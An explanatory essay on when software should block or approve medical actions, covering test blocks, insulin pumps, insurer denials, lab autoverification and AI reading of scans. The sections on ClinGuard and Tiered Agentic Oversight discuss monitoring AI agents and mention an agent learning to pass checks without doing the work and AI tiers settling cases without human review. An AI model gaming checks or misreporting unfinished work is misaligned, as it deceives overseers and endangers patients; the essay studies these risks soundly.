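These findings support the claim that a block succeeds where a warning fails, but they are weak evidence that patients' health improved. The comparison was not randomised. More importantly, a hospital reports an infection only when a test is positive, so fewer tests mean fewer reported infections even if just as many patients are ill. The share of positive tests stayed stable as testing fell, which suggests that the avoided tests would have been positive about as often as those performed. Some of the undetected positives would have been harmless carriage, and some may have been real infections.

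The hospital also has a financial interest in the result. American hospitals face penalties for high rates of positive tests after a patient's third day. *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing* describes executives who approached the infection specialists explicitly to lower that rate. Blocking a test can save such a hospital money, just as refusing treatment saves an insurer money, so its blocks deserve the same suspicion.

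Some hospitals have designed their blocks to avoid the Philadelphia problem. At UNC, a specialist physician can approve exceptions. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe a block at UMass Memorial Medical Center that operates only from 7am to 5pm on weekdays and links to a group chat where clinicians can ask for approval. The limited hours leave nights and weekends unprotected, but they are a sensible way to avoid blocking clinicians when nobody is available to lift the block.

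The label "hard stop" can also be misleading. The one in *Three stages of laboratory stewardship* was only a prompt for clinicians to acknowledge that the patient had enough loose stools and no laxatives, which makes it a soft stop under the definitions used here. The hospital later had an on-call specialist review the orders at any hour.

### Insulin pumps that can stop

An insulin pump delivers insulin continuously to people with diabetes. Too much can push blood glucose dangerously low, especially at night, when the patient may sleep through an alarm. Some pumps connect to a glucose sensor and suspend delivery when the reading falls below a set level. The original versions could stop insulin on their own but not increase it, so they are a clear example of authority to block without authority to treat.

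Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) tested this feature in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. They randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes and a history of low glucose at night to a pump and sensor with or without automatic suspension. Over three months, people with the feature averaged 1.5 night-time episodes of low glucose a week, compared with 2.2 in the control group. A combined measure of how low glucose fell and for how long was 37.5% lower with the feature. Four people in the control group had a severe episode, and nobody with the feature did.

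Stopping insulin could raise blood glucose too far. Average glucose control over the three months was similar in both groups, and no one developed ketoacidosis, the life-threatening result of too little insulin. The pump stopped for at most two hours, and the patient could restart it sooner.

The pump's automatic restart probably matters most, because a patient who sleeps through the whole event still gets insulin again. In Philadelphia, the block lasted until a busy clinician remembered to make a call. The pump also has a better trigger, because its sensor measures the danger itself, while two drug names in a record indicate only that a danger is possible.

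| Block | What triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and antibiotic, Philadelphia | Orders for both drugs | A phone call, or one accepted reason |
| *C. difficile* test, five Michigan hospitals | Among other triggers, a laxative in the past 48 hours | A medical director's override, or 48 hours without laxatives |
| Insulin pump | A glucose reading below a set level | The patient, or two hours passing |

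*Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes the Michigan block, which falls between the other two. It has a specific trigger and shows the clinician whom to contact. It lifts once its condition no longer applies, but someone still has to reorder the test.

A short pause in insulin is safe only because the body tolerates two hours without it fairly well. If a pump delivering a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up stopped for ten minutes, she could die. Because stopping isn't always the cautious choice, designers have to establish how long the patient can safely go without the treatment, and end the block or bring in a human before then.

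### When an AI proposes the action

The case for blocking is stronger when an AI agent proposes the action. Much of the case against blocking is that it overrules a clinician who may know better, but here no clinician has made a decision yet. The agent also usually works from the same record as the system that checks it, so blocking it discards less information than blocking a clinician would. And an agent won't get irritated by repeated rejections or forget to resubmit after an interruption.

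However, a wrong refusal still harms the patient. If developers reward an agent for getting proposals through, it may also learn to write text that passes the checks without doing the work, much as doctors clicked through the pain assessment.

### *ClinGuard*

*ClinGuard*, the governance framework for coordination work, is designed for this situation. In its worked example, an AI agent arranges a patient's discharge to a nursing facility and proposes each step, such as sending the referral. A separate component called the sentinel tests each proposal against fixed rules before the step is carried out. It makes five checks in order and stops at the first failure: whether the agent has permission, whether every claim has a source, whether the hospital's and insurer's requirements are met, whether the proposal is complete, and whether a named human is responsible.

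The sentinel can approve a proposal, return it for revision, veto it or escalate it. A missing document usually leads to revision. A prohibited step leads to a veto and goes to a human reviewer, so even a veto works as a hold. Revision is useful because an AI agent can correct its own mistakes with little effort. In a test of 674 transactions, 656 went back for revision, for an average of two and a half rounds each, which few doctors would tolerate. The checks took about a tenth of a second, compared with a typical total of around 25 seconds.

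To test whether the sentinel catches errors, the researchers took 200 proposals based on synthetic patients and 100 based on real hospital records, and inserted five kinds of fault into each. Some altered proposals cited a policy that doesn't exist, and others reported unfinished work as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the right check fired on the altered proposal and not on the original. The sentinel caught 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% in the set based on real records.

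These figures understate the sentinel's performance on one kind of fault, a missing prerequisite. Every original proposal already lacked a required screening form, so the check was firing before anyone inserted the fault. The sentinel caught at least 99% of the other four kinds. But the figures also overstate its performance, because the researchers derived the faults from the rules that the sentinel enforces. Errors that no rule covers may be more common in a real hospital, and the test didn't measure how well the sentinel catches them.

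The larger gap is that the tests can't show how often the system would wrongly refuse a sound proposal, because no transaction reached approval. This was partly because the records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact information. Encouragingly, the four other checks raised only two alerts on the unaltered synthetic proposals, both for malformed policy identifiers. But real hospital records have missing forms too, and a patient whose discharge is blocked over missing paperwork keeps occupying a bed.

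The framework's rules lean further towards blocking. If the sentinel cannot verify the current policy, reach the component that authorises actions or write to its log, it authorises nothing. This prevents unchecked actions, but an outage would stop all the work that depends on the sentinel, so a hospital would need a manual alternative. The rules are also harder to loosen than to tighten. Someone must review any transactions that a proposed change would newly block, but a named person must approve a change that would newly allow transactions. That makes sense if wrong approvals are worse than wrong blocks, but over several years it could leave a hospital with many blocks that nobody has made the effort to remove.

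The researchers have built the decision log, the checks and the rules for nursing-facility placement, and have run them on past records. They have not built the connection that would let the system act in a commercial health record, or the five other workflows, which include prior authorization and hospital-to-home discharge. The "circuit breaker" that reduces the agent's autonomy is built, but its triggers have not been tested in live conditions. The researchers plan a trial at Duke University that will begin in shadow mode and then require human sign-off for every external action. So far, *ClinGuard* provides evidence that software can enforce written rules quickly, but not that doing so helps patients.

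### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Fixed rules can't cover every unsafe proposal, so another approach has AI agents judge each case. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, arrange language-model agents in three tiers, loosely modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. One agent chooses the kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns agents with that expertise to tiers. Each reviewing agent gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, or the tier as a whole does, the case can go to the next tier. A final agent reads everything and gives an overall risk level and recommendations.

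The system did better than single models and other multi-agent systems on four of five safety benchmarks. On one that tests ethical decisions about which patients to treat first, it scored 62.0% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.1% for the next best methods. The researchers also replaced some agents with ones told to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as the number of these agents grew, but stayed above those of two rival systems.

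The experiments suggest putting the best reviewers in the first tier. Removing the first-tier agents did the most damage, and using the strongest models only in that tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This makes sense in a system built on escalation, because a dangerous case that the first tier judges safe never reaches the later tiers. Many hospitals do the reverse, with the most junior person seeing the patient first.

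Kim and colleagues also asked clinicians to give the system feedback on triage cases, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. Despite this large gain, a system that still gets two in five cases wrong with expert help is poorly suited to issuing final refusals. The agents often requested human oversight even when they were highly confident, mostly because they rated the risk as high or critical. This is sensible, and a simple confidence cutoff would not have sent those cases to a human.

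None of this tests blocking directly. The system outputs a judgment about risk, which was not connected to prescriptions, referrals or any other action. Some of the benchmarks use language models to grade the answers. A hospital that wanted to turn the judgments into blocks would have to decide which risk level stops an action, how long the stop lasts and who can lift it. It would also have to decide whether to keep the feature that lets a higher tier reject an escalation and send the case back down, because this could allow AI agents to settle a disputed case without any human seeing it.

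## Whether a wrong approval or a wrong refusal does more harm

Each of these designs reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a hospital or insurer has to know which does more harm. This differs between settings, partly because approval has opposite effects in some of them.

### What approval does

An insurer's approval lets a patient have treatment that a doctor has already recommended, while a clinic's approval of a prescription renewal gives the patient more of a drug that may no longer suit them. When software approves a chest scan as normal, the patient goes home without a second scan or a biopsy, so the approval has the same effect as refusing further care.

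Letting AI approve but not refuse is cautious in insurance, because software then can't deny anyone treatment on its own. For scans, the same rule lets software end an investigation on its own but requires a human to continue one, which is the wrong way round if a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan. In prescribing, the rule could be either cautious or reckless, because taking a drug can harm a patient and so can going without it.

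The table describes typical cases, and all of them have exceptions.

| Setting | Error | Who is hurt | How soon | Can anyone undo it? | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's drug order | Wrong approval | The patient, from the drug | Minutes to weeks | Sometimes, with an antidote or by stopping the drug | Ward staff in hospital, perhaps nobody at home |
| | Wrong refusal | The patient, from missing treatment | Hours to days | Usually, if someone reorders in time | The clinician, unless she gets distracted |
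| Patient's renewal request | Wrong approval | The patient, from the drug | Often weeks or months | Often, if a test reveals the problem | Perhaps nobody until the next test or visit |
| | Wrong refusal | The patient, from the gap | A day or so for insulin, longer for most drugs | Usually, until the gap causes harm | The patient, who may not know the danger |
| Test or scan | Wrong approval (a false all-clear) | The patient with missed disease | Hours for a heart attack, years for some cancers | Less and less as the disease advances | Usually nobody until symptoms appear |
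| | Wrong refusal (a needless further test) | The patient who has the test | Days to weeks | Mostly, though not a complication of a biopsy | The doctor who reads the next test |
| Insurer's review | Wrong approval | Whoever funds the plan, and the patient if the care is harmful | Weeks to months | Rarely, once the patient has had the care | Hardly anyone |
| | Wrong refusal | The patient | Days to months | By appeal, if the patient can wait | The patient and doctor |

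In all four settings, people usually learn of a refusal sooner than a wrong approval. A patient notices when he is refused something he wanted, but he has no reason to complain about a wrong approval. However, people who know about a refusal may not know that it was a mistake, especially in insurance.

### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, or about 380,000, which is about 9% of all denials.

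KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, six large insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. Much of the apparent change from 2024 may come from KFF's decision to weight the newer averages by each insurer's membership, which gives more influence to UnitedHealth, an insurer that denies a large share of relatively few requests. The newer figures also omit the share of denials that people appealed, so they don't provide a newer value for the 9%.

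Some denials do harm. In a 2025 survey of privately insured adults under 65, reported in the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, 41% of those with a prior authorization denial in the household said it delayed care, and 28% said it made a health problem worse. These are patients' own accounts, and nobody checked whether the denied care would have helped. According to the same report, prior authorization can protect people from useless or dangerous care, so some of these denials may have been right.

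### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Appeals to Medicare Advantage insurers over care after a hospital stay show why we can't conclude from the 2024 figures that four in five denials are wrong. The first three columns of figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last column is the product of the two before it.

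| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The nursing facility denials look more than twice as bad as the others when judged by successful appeals, but the share of all denials that were reversed differs by only about four percentage points. The appeals can't show which type of care has the most wrong denials, because most patients in every row never appealed.

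People who appeal a refusal probably have stronger cases on average than those who don't, so the overturn rate among appeals is probably higher than the error rate among all refusals. But some people with strong cases give up. The Commonwealth Fund found that many who didn't appeal thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right to appeal, or didn't know whom to contact.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the denial was a mistake. The doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal, in which case the insurer could have been right both times. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to reverse denials, because any they uphold go automatically to an outside reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. In 2025, insurers reversed only 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the insurance marketplaces, which have no such automatic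 review, KFF reports. Even for inpatient rehabilitation alone, the reversal rate ranged from 14% to 86% between insurers, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

Appeals data alone can't show how often denials are wrong. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *o* the share of appealed denials that were wrong, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The error rate for all denials is then *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*) × *u*. Appeals data provide *a* and a rough estimate of *o*, but not *u*. With the 2024 figures, the error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong.

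### The Inspector General's sample

Checking a random sample of denials gives an estimate of how often refusals are wrong. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, did this and found that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for them.

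The sample began with 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts compared each eligible case with the rules, and physicians read the records where the decision depended on medical need. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted a denied service as medically necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed. The 13% rate, applied to all 12,273 denials that week, comes to about 1,600 people.

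Combining this with appeals data gives a rough estimate of how many unappealed denials were wrong. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won a little over 80% of those appeals, so about 6 in every 100 denials were overturned. If all of those were mistakes, and 13 in every 100 denials were wrong, then the other 7 stood because nobody appealed them. On these numbers, about 8% of unappealed denials were wrong, compared with about 80% of appealed ones, but unappealed denials still accounted for more than half of all the mistakes. The two sources cover different periods and insurers, so the split is only approximate.

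The 13% figure covers a single week several years ago, and the reviewers saw only the records that insurers gave them. Some of the denials may also have been lawful, because insurers had applied their own stricter criteria and Medicare's guidance didn't make clear whether they could. A federal rule has since barred Medicare Advantage plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, which may have lowered the rate. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that an internal UnitedHealth review in November 2026 covered how the company writes its medical policies but not how reviewers apply them, so it doesn't provide a newer figure.

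The stricter criteria also limit what a human reviewer can achieve. One insurer refused a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome a $112 walker because its rules allowed only one such device every five years, even though the patient couldn't walk safely with a cane. Either software or a conscientious clinician could have issued that denial by following the rule.

Finally, the Inspector General sampled only denials, so the study can't show whether wrong denials or wrong approvals were more common, let alone which did more harm. Insurers denied about 5% of requests at the time, so wrong denials amounted to perhaps 1 in 150 of all requests.

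### When a prescription lapses

A wrong refusal in prescribing can kill within days. Kevin Houdeshell, who was 36 and had diabetes, ran out of insulin over the New Year's holiday. His prescription had expired, he couldn't reach his doctor, and the law forbade the pharmacist to dispense more without speaking to a physician. He died of diabetic ketoacidosis in January 2014, according to The Lund Report. The law blocked the refill even though no one had decided that he should go without insulin.

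Twenty-six states have passed versions of "Kevin's Law" since 2016, which lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency supply of a long-term drug when the prescriber can't be reached. About 17 more have similar rules, though pharmacists and patients often don't know about them, according to T1International's *Kevin's Law*.

Most lapses are less dramatic, and researchers can't simply compare people who stop their drugs with people who don't, because the groups differ in too many other ways. Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024), in *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, avoided this problem by using a quirk of Medicare's drug benefit. New members got the same spending allowance for the year whichever month they joined, and paid full price for their drugs once it ran out. People join in the month they turn 65, so those born early in the year had to make the allowance last more months.

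Among people with high drug spending, those with smaller monthly budgets took fewer drugs and died more often. Each $100 cut in the monthly budget raised mortality by 13.9%, or about 16 more deaths per 100,000 people per month. The effect was larger than 527 of 541 comparison estimates from similar groups whose birth month didn't affect their drug budget, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

One reason the effect is so large is *rebound*, in which abruptly stopping a drug leaves the patient worse off than if he had never taken it. Chandra and colleagues describe an old trial that alternated propranolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug, with a placebo in 20 patients. Ten patients had serious heart problems during the trial, all in the placebo weeks. In another study, heart attack patients whose hospital had stopped their statins were 69% more likely to die or have a second attack than patients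 who had never taken statins. Refusing to renew a drug can therefore do more harm than refusing to start it, even if the drug's benefit is the same in both cases.

Patients often don't recognise this danger. Only a third of those surveyed thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences. Doctors would struggle to notice it too. Chandra and colleagues calculate that a physician would need perfect recall and 30,000 patients with randomly assigned interruptions to detect a 35% rise in a 1% death rate.

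These results undermine the assumption that withholding a drug until someone can review it is the safe choice. They don't measure the risk of a four-day gap in one man's lisinopril, because the price rise affected all of a patient's drugs at once and the patients were heavy users.

### When nobody reassesses the patient

Chandra and colleagues studied only lapses. The opposite error, renewing a drug that should have been stopped, is harder to isolate because the patient keeps taking the same tablets and nothing changes abruptly. The case for reassessment rests more on what doctors know about particular drugs. Lithium, for instance, can damage the kidneys over time, and failing kidneys let it build up to a poisonous level. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, so a prescription that suited a woman last year may be dangerous if she is now pregnant.

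The risk from skipping one review is usually smaller than the risk from skipping many in a row. Suppose a patient's drug has a 1% chance each month of becoming unsuitable. The chance that it has become unsuitable is about 3% three months after a clinician's last review, and about 21% after two years of automatic renewals. Software that renews a prescription indefinitely therefore needs a different justification from software that renews it once, even if both make the same checks each time.

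Which error does more harm also depends on the drug. The earlier decision rule, which counted a wrong approval as five times as bad as a wrong refusal, set the limit for automatic approval at a 2.5% chance that the request is bad. Reversing the two penalties, which may be more accurate for insulin, raises that limit to about 29%. The software should then refuse on its own only if the chance that the request is bad is at least about 95%. A clinic that uses the same penalties for every drug will be too strict with some and too lax with others.

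### Visible and reversible mistakes

An institution could let software decide alone wherever its mistakes would be visible and reversible, instead of letting it only approve or only refuse. A mistake is visible if someone who can correct it finds out about it, and reversible if the correction leaves the patient about as well off as before. Because the same test applies to approvals and refusals, software could be allowed to approve alone in one setting and refuse alone in another.

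In theory, letting AI make the decisions whose errors are easiest to notice and reverse would favour automated denials in insurance, the opposite of what the new state laws require. A denied patient gets a letter and can appeal, while nobody complains about an unnecessary scan and the insurer can't take it back.

In practice, the denials do much worse on both counts. Patients learn from the letter that they were refused, but not that the refusal was a mistake, and on the rough 2019 figures more than half of wrong denials were never appealed. Patients who did appeal a nursing facility denial waited around six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center. *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises law professor Jennifer Oliva's argument that insurers could even use software to pick out expensive patients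 who are unlikely to survive a long appeal. A right to appeal is therefore weak evidence that a mistake can be reversed, and the share of mistakes corrected in time would be much better evidence.

"In time" matters because many mistakes are reversible only at first. A machine's mistake is tolerable if someone notices and corrects it before it does lasting harm. The insulin pump that restarts itself after two hours meets this condition. A renewal for a patient with rising potassium may not, because his next blood test could be months away and high potassium can stop the heart without much warning. A clinic could change that by booking a test for the following week.

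### Where visibility and reversibility conflict

Seeing a mistake helps only if the person who sees it has the power and the time to act. Houdeshell and the pharmacist both knew straight away that he had no insulin, but neither could authorise more, and the harm was irreversible. Similarly, in Philadelphia, the clinician saw that the antibiotic had been blocked but then probably forgot the phone call, and the patient waited three days for the drug.

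Other mistakes are easy to reverse but hard to notice, so software can repeat them until someone happens to look. One Medicare Advantage insurer's claims system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and rejected a $108 bill as out-of-network. The insurer found the fault only because the Inspector General had asked for the file, and it then reported that 163 other payment requests might be affected.

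When one error is harder to reverse and the other is harder to detect, irreversibility should probably count for more, because institutions can do more about poor visibility. They can check a random sample of decisions, as the Inspector General did, or schedule a follow-up test. Nobody can reverse a death, although a designer can sometimes limit how much a single decision commits people to. For example, an emergency supply of insulin can keep the patient alive without committing anyone to another year of the same prescription.

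The principle does not settle cases in which both errors are irreversible. A patient on a blood thinner may have a stroke if the clinic refuses a renewal and a fatal bleed if it approves one. Referring that request to a human, as the principle would require, is sensible when staff are available, but on a holiday it recreates the rule that failed Houdeshell. The clinic therefore still needs a default for the hours when nobody answers, and it has to choose that default by comparing the two harms.

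When a clinician renews the wrong drug, the mistake is as hard to detect as when software does it. Human review helps if clinicians make fewer of these mistakes than the software, or less harmful ones. Judging that requires evidence about clinicians' performance rather than about how easy the mistakes are to detect.

For scans, the principle mostly supports the reverse of an approve-or-escalate design. If software wrongly sends a patient for a second look, the next test will usually reveal the mistake, but a wrongly cleared scan may go unnoticed until the disease is harder to treat. A second look can also lead to unnoticed harm, because some tumours would never have caused symptoms, and a patient who has one removed will probably believe that the scan saved his life. Still, a hospital that wanted software to clear scans alone would have a harder task, because it would have to re-read a sample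 of the cleared scans and follow those patients long enough to find the cancers that both readings missed.

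## Whether approvals that no human sees can be kept safe

Laboratories have released test results without human review for years, and some European hospitals can now let software report X-rays as normal. The error rate of these unseen approvals depends on the task, and measuring it can take far more checking than an institution expects.

### Laboratory results

Suppose the man on lisinopril has his potassium tested. A machine analyses the sample, and software either sends the result to his doctor or holds it for a specialist. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, a 2026 evaluation, describes a typical set of rules for this step. The software applies all the rules at once. If the result breaks any of them, the software holds it and shows the specialist the reason.

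Some rules concern the analyser and the sample. Laboratories regularly test control samples with known values, and automatic release stops if the analyser measures one incorrectly. The software also holds a result if the analyser gives a warning or if the sample shows signs of burst blood cells, which can falsely raise the potassium reading.

The result must also fall within the range that the machine can measure reliably and within the laboratory's limits for automatic release. *Critical values*, such as a potassium of 7, are extreme enough to threaten the patient's life. They go to a person even when nothing suggests a mistake, because somebody has to phone the doctor.

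A *delta check* compares the result with the patient's previous one. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* shows how much the choice of limit matters. HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, is reported as a percentage. The laboratory calculated that a relative change of more than 8.5% was unlikely to be ordinary variation. A rise from 9.0% to 9.6% is a relative change of 6.7%, so it passes, but a simpler rule that holds any change above 0.5 percentage points would stop it. The relative rule held 1.2% of results and the simpler one held 4.6%.

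Consistency rules compare several tests on the same sample. For example, some blood tubes contain EDTA, a chemical that prevents clotting. If EDTA gets into a sample being tested for potassium, measured potassium can rise while calcium falls, a pattern that illness seldom produces. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* uses these rules to catch contaminated, clotted and delayed samples.

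Release rates vary widely. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, a laboratory automatically released 78.86% of the 83,699 blood-clotting samples it processed in the second half of 2017. Each of the four tests passed about 93% of the time, but a single failure held the whole sample. The HbA1c laboratory's four versions released between 78.8% and 83.7%. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* covers 20 laboratories, one of which released only 43% even after improvements, partly because delta checks were holding good results.

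A held result isn't necessarily wrong. In the clotting laboratory, analyser warnings stopped about 120 items a month, and no sample failed the control check. In the HbA1c laboratory, experienced operators examined the results that one version of the software had held and confirmed that each had broken a rule. This shows that the software applied its rules correctly, but not how many of the held results were mistaken. The operators' check also couldn't find wrong results that had passed every rule.

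Laboratories can probably tolerate this gap because a doctor still sees the result. If a patient's potassium level doesn't fit how they look and feel, the doctor can repeat the test. Autoverification only checks whether the measurement is reliable, and the doctor still decides what it means for the patient.

### Drug orders

Releasing a drug order without a pharmacist is riskier, because a nurse may give the drug within minutes. Inspectors of American hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order before anyone dispenses the drug, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*. The exceptions include emergencies, when the hospital accepts an unreviewed order because waiting would be more dangerous for the patient, not because software has shown the order to be safe.

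A hospital could adapt the laboratory's rules to routine drug orders. Software would check that the dose is within the usual range, compare it with the patient's last dose, and hold the order if a recent kidney test is missing. Orders for high-risk drugs would always go to a pharmacist, just as critical laboratory values go to a specialist.

But the pharmacist also considers whether the drug suits this patient, given their age, weight, allergies, kidney function and other medicines. A dose can pass every range check even when the drug is wrong for the patient. Published release and error rates also seem much scarcer for drug orders than for laboratory results, so success in the laboratory is weak evidence for extending automatic release to drug orders on the ward.

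### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received its European certification, the CE mark, in March 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of a hospital's daily reporting. The company starts each installation by running the software on the hospital's past X-rays.

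The early evidence came from Denmark, where Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals (RSNA, *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*). Two chest radiologists judged each image without seeing the software's answer, and a third settled disagreements. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays, and caught 99.1% of the abnormal ones (Medical Xpress, 2023).

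The software caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, but about 1 in 13 of its normal reports was wrong in some way. Most of these hospital patients had something abnormal, so the 0.9% it missed came to 10 X-rays, and it had cleared only 130. Plesner said that none of the 10 was a major mistake.

According to RSNA, a second Danish study, published in 2024, found that AI could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than radiologists made. However, Health Tech World's *Ruling out abnormal pathology on chest X-rays with AI* reports that the AI's mistakes were more severe on average. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account. He concludes that software must miss less than radiologists do just to maintain the current standard of care.

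In the newest large test, *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026), Storey, Chung and colleagues ran a different product silently for a year at five British hospital sites, while radiologists reported every X-ray as usual. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the radiologist's report and found 31 clinically significant misses, which is 0.25% of the X-rays it classified as normal, or 1 in 400. The paper gives a miss rate of 0.05% because it divides by all the X-rays, including those the software didn't classify as normal. The true rate could be higher than 0.25%, because the experts didn't look for findings that the software and the radiologist had both missed.

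Software can miss many abnormal X-rays and still have a low error rate among the X-rays it clears. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which software cleared between 15% and 99.8% of X-rays. In an Indian study and a Russian one, about 1 in 1,000 cleared X-rays was abnormal. But the Indian software missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, while the Russian software missed only about 0.1%. The Indian error rate was low because only 0.3% of the X-rays in that study were abnormal. A hospital therefore needs to know both how often a clearance is wrong and what share of abnormal X-rays the software clears.

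Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice, which seems premature. Only two of the 11 studies followed new patients as they arrived. One of those was the Russian study, which Vasilev also led. The review's reconstructed counts for that study show no false alarms in more than 315,000 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe of any screening test.

### Low-risk mammograms

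More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Software that cleared every mammogram without analyzing any of them would therefore be right more than 99% of the time.

The Spanish AITIC trial gives a more useful measure. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues had 31,301 women's mammograms assessed in two ways. In the standard approach, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, cleared those scoring 7 or below, and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support. The software cleared 19,917 mammograms, or 63.6%.

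The two approaches together found 252 cancers, of which 11 were among the mammograms the software cleared. If it had cleared the same number of mammograms at random, they would have included about 160 of the cancers, so its total was roughly 93% lower than chance. The 11 are a minimum, because the trial couldn't count cancers that neither approach found. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. On the published workload figures, that is about 1 cancer in 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans, compared with 1 in 5,400 cleared standard mammograms. The numbers are small, but a programme that uses both types of scan should audit them separately.

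The AI approach found more cancers overall, 228 compared with 198. The gain came from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, so it doesn't show that leaving the cleared ones unread is harmless. If radiologists had read those too, they would presumably have found the other 11 cancers. Clearing those mammograms saved 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each known cancer missed. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably accept that.

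The AI approach also recalled more women for further tests (5.5% compared with 4.8%). Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this was within the trial's limit, but the limit was a 5% relative increase and recalls rose by nearly 15%.

| Test | Cleared by software | Known misses among those cleared | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Denmark, 2023 | 130 (8.5%) | 10 with any abnormality | 1 in 13 |
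| Storey and colleagues, 2026 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 clinically significant findings | 1 in 400 |
| AITIC, 2026 | 19,917 (64%) | 11 cancers | 1 in 1,800 |

The rates aren't directly comparable, since each study counted a different kind of miss.

### What regulators permit

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara won the first CE mark for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), the certificate covers organised screening and excludes women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read every mammogram that the software doesn't clear. But Vara's main study, of more than 460,000 women, tested AI support for radiologists who still read the mammograms. Use will depend on each country's guidelines, MedTech Dive reports, and Vara doesn't expect immediate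 adoption.

Britain's radiation rules still prohibit autonomous reporting by requiring a human to sign off every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, 2026). Data-protection law adds a right to opt out of significant decisions that are fully automated. A recent American step is more cautious than Vara's certificate. In June 2026, the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to software that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale.

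### Why missed errors stay hidden

Researchers know about the misses in these trials only because radiologists read the same images. Radiology departments normally find mistakes by comparing one reader's report with another's, and Nash and colleagues point out that this no longer works when no human reads the images.

The patient is unlikely to notice the mistake either. If a cancer appears two years later, someone has to re-examine the earlier mammogram to tell whether it was visible then. Staff seldom report problems with medical devices, so Nash and colleagues consider incident reports inadequate as well. Because the mammogram is recorded as "normal", a developer who later trains a model on that record will count the mistake as a success.

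Vara's answer is a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks changes in equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if any of them moves outside set limits. This should catch a large fault, such as a new scanner whose images the software misreads, but is less likely to catch a small one. If a site screens 20,000 women a year and finds 120 cancers, chance alone would typically change the number found by about 11 from year to year, so 10 extra missed cancers would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

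### Finding the errors

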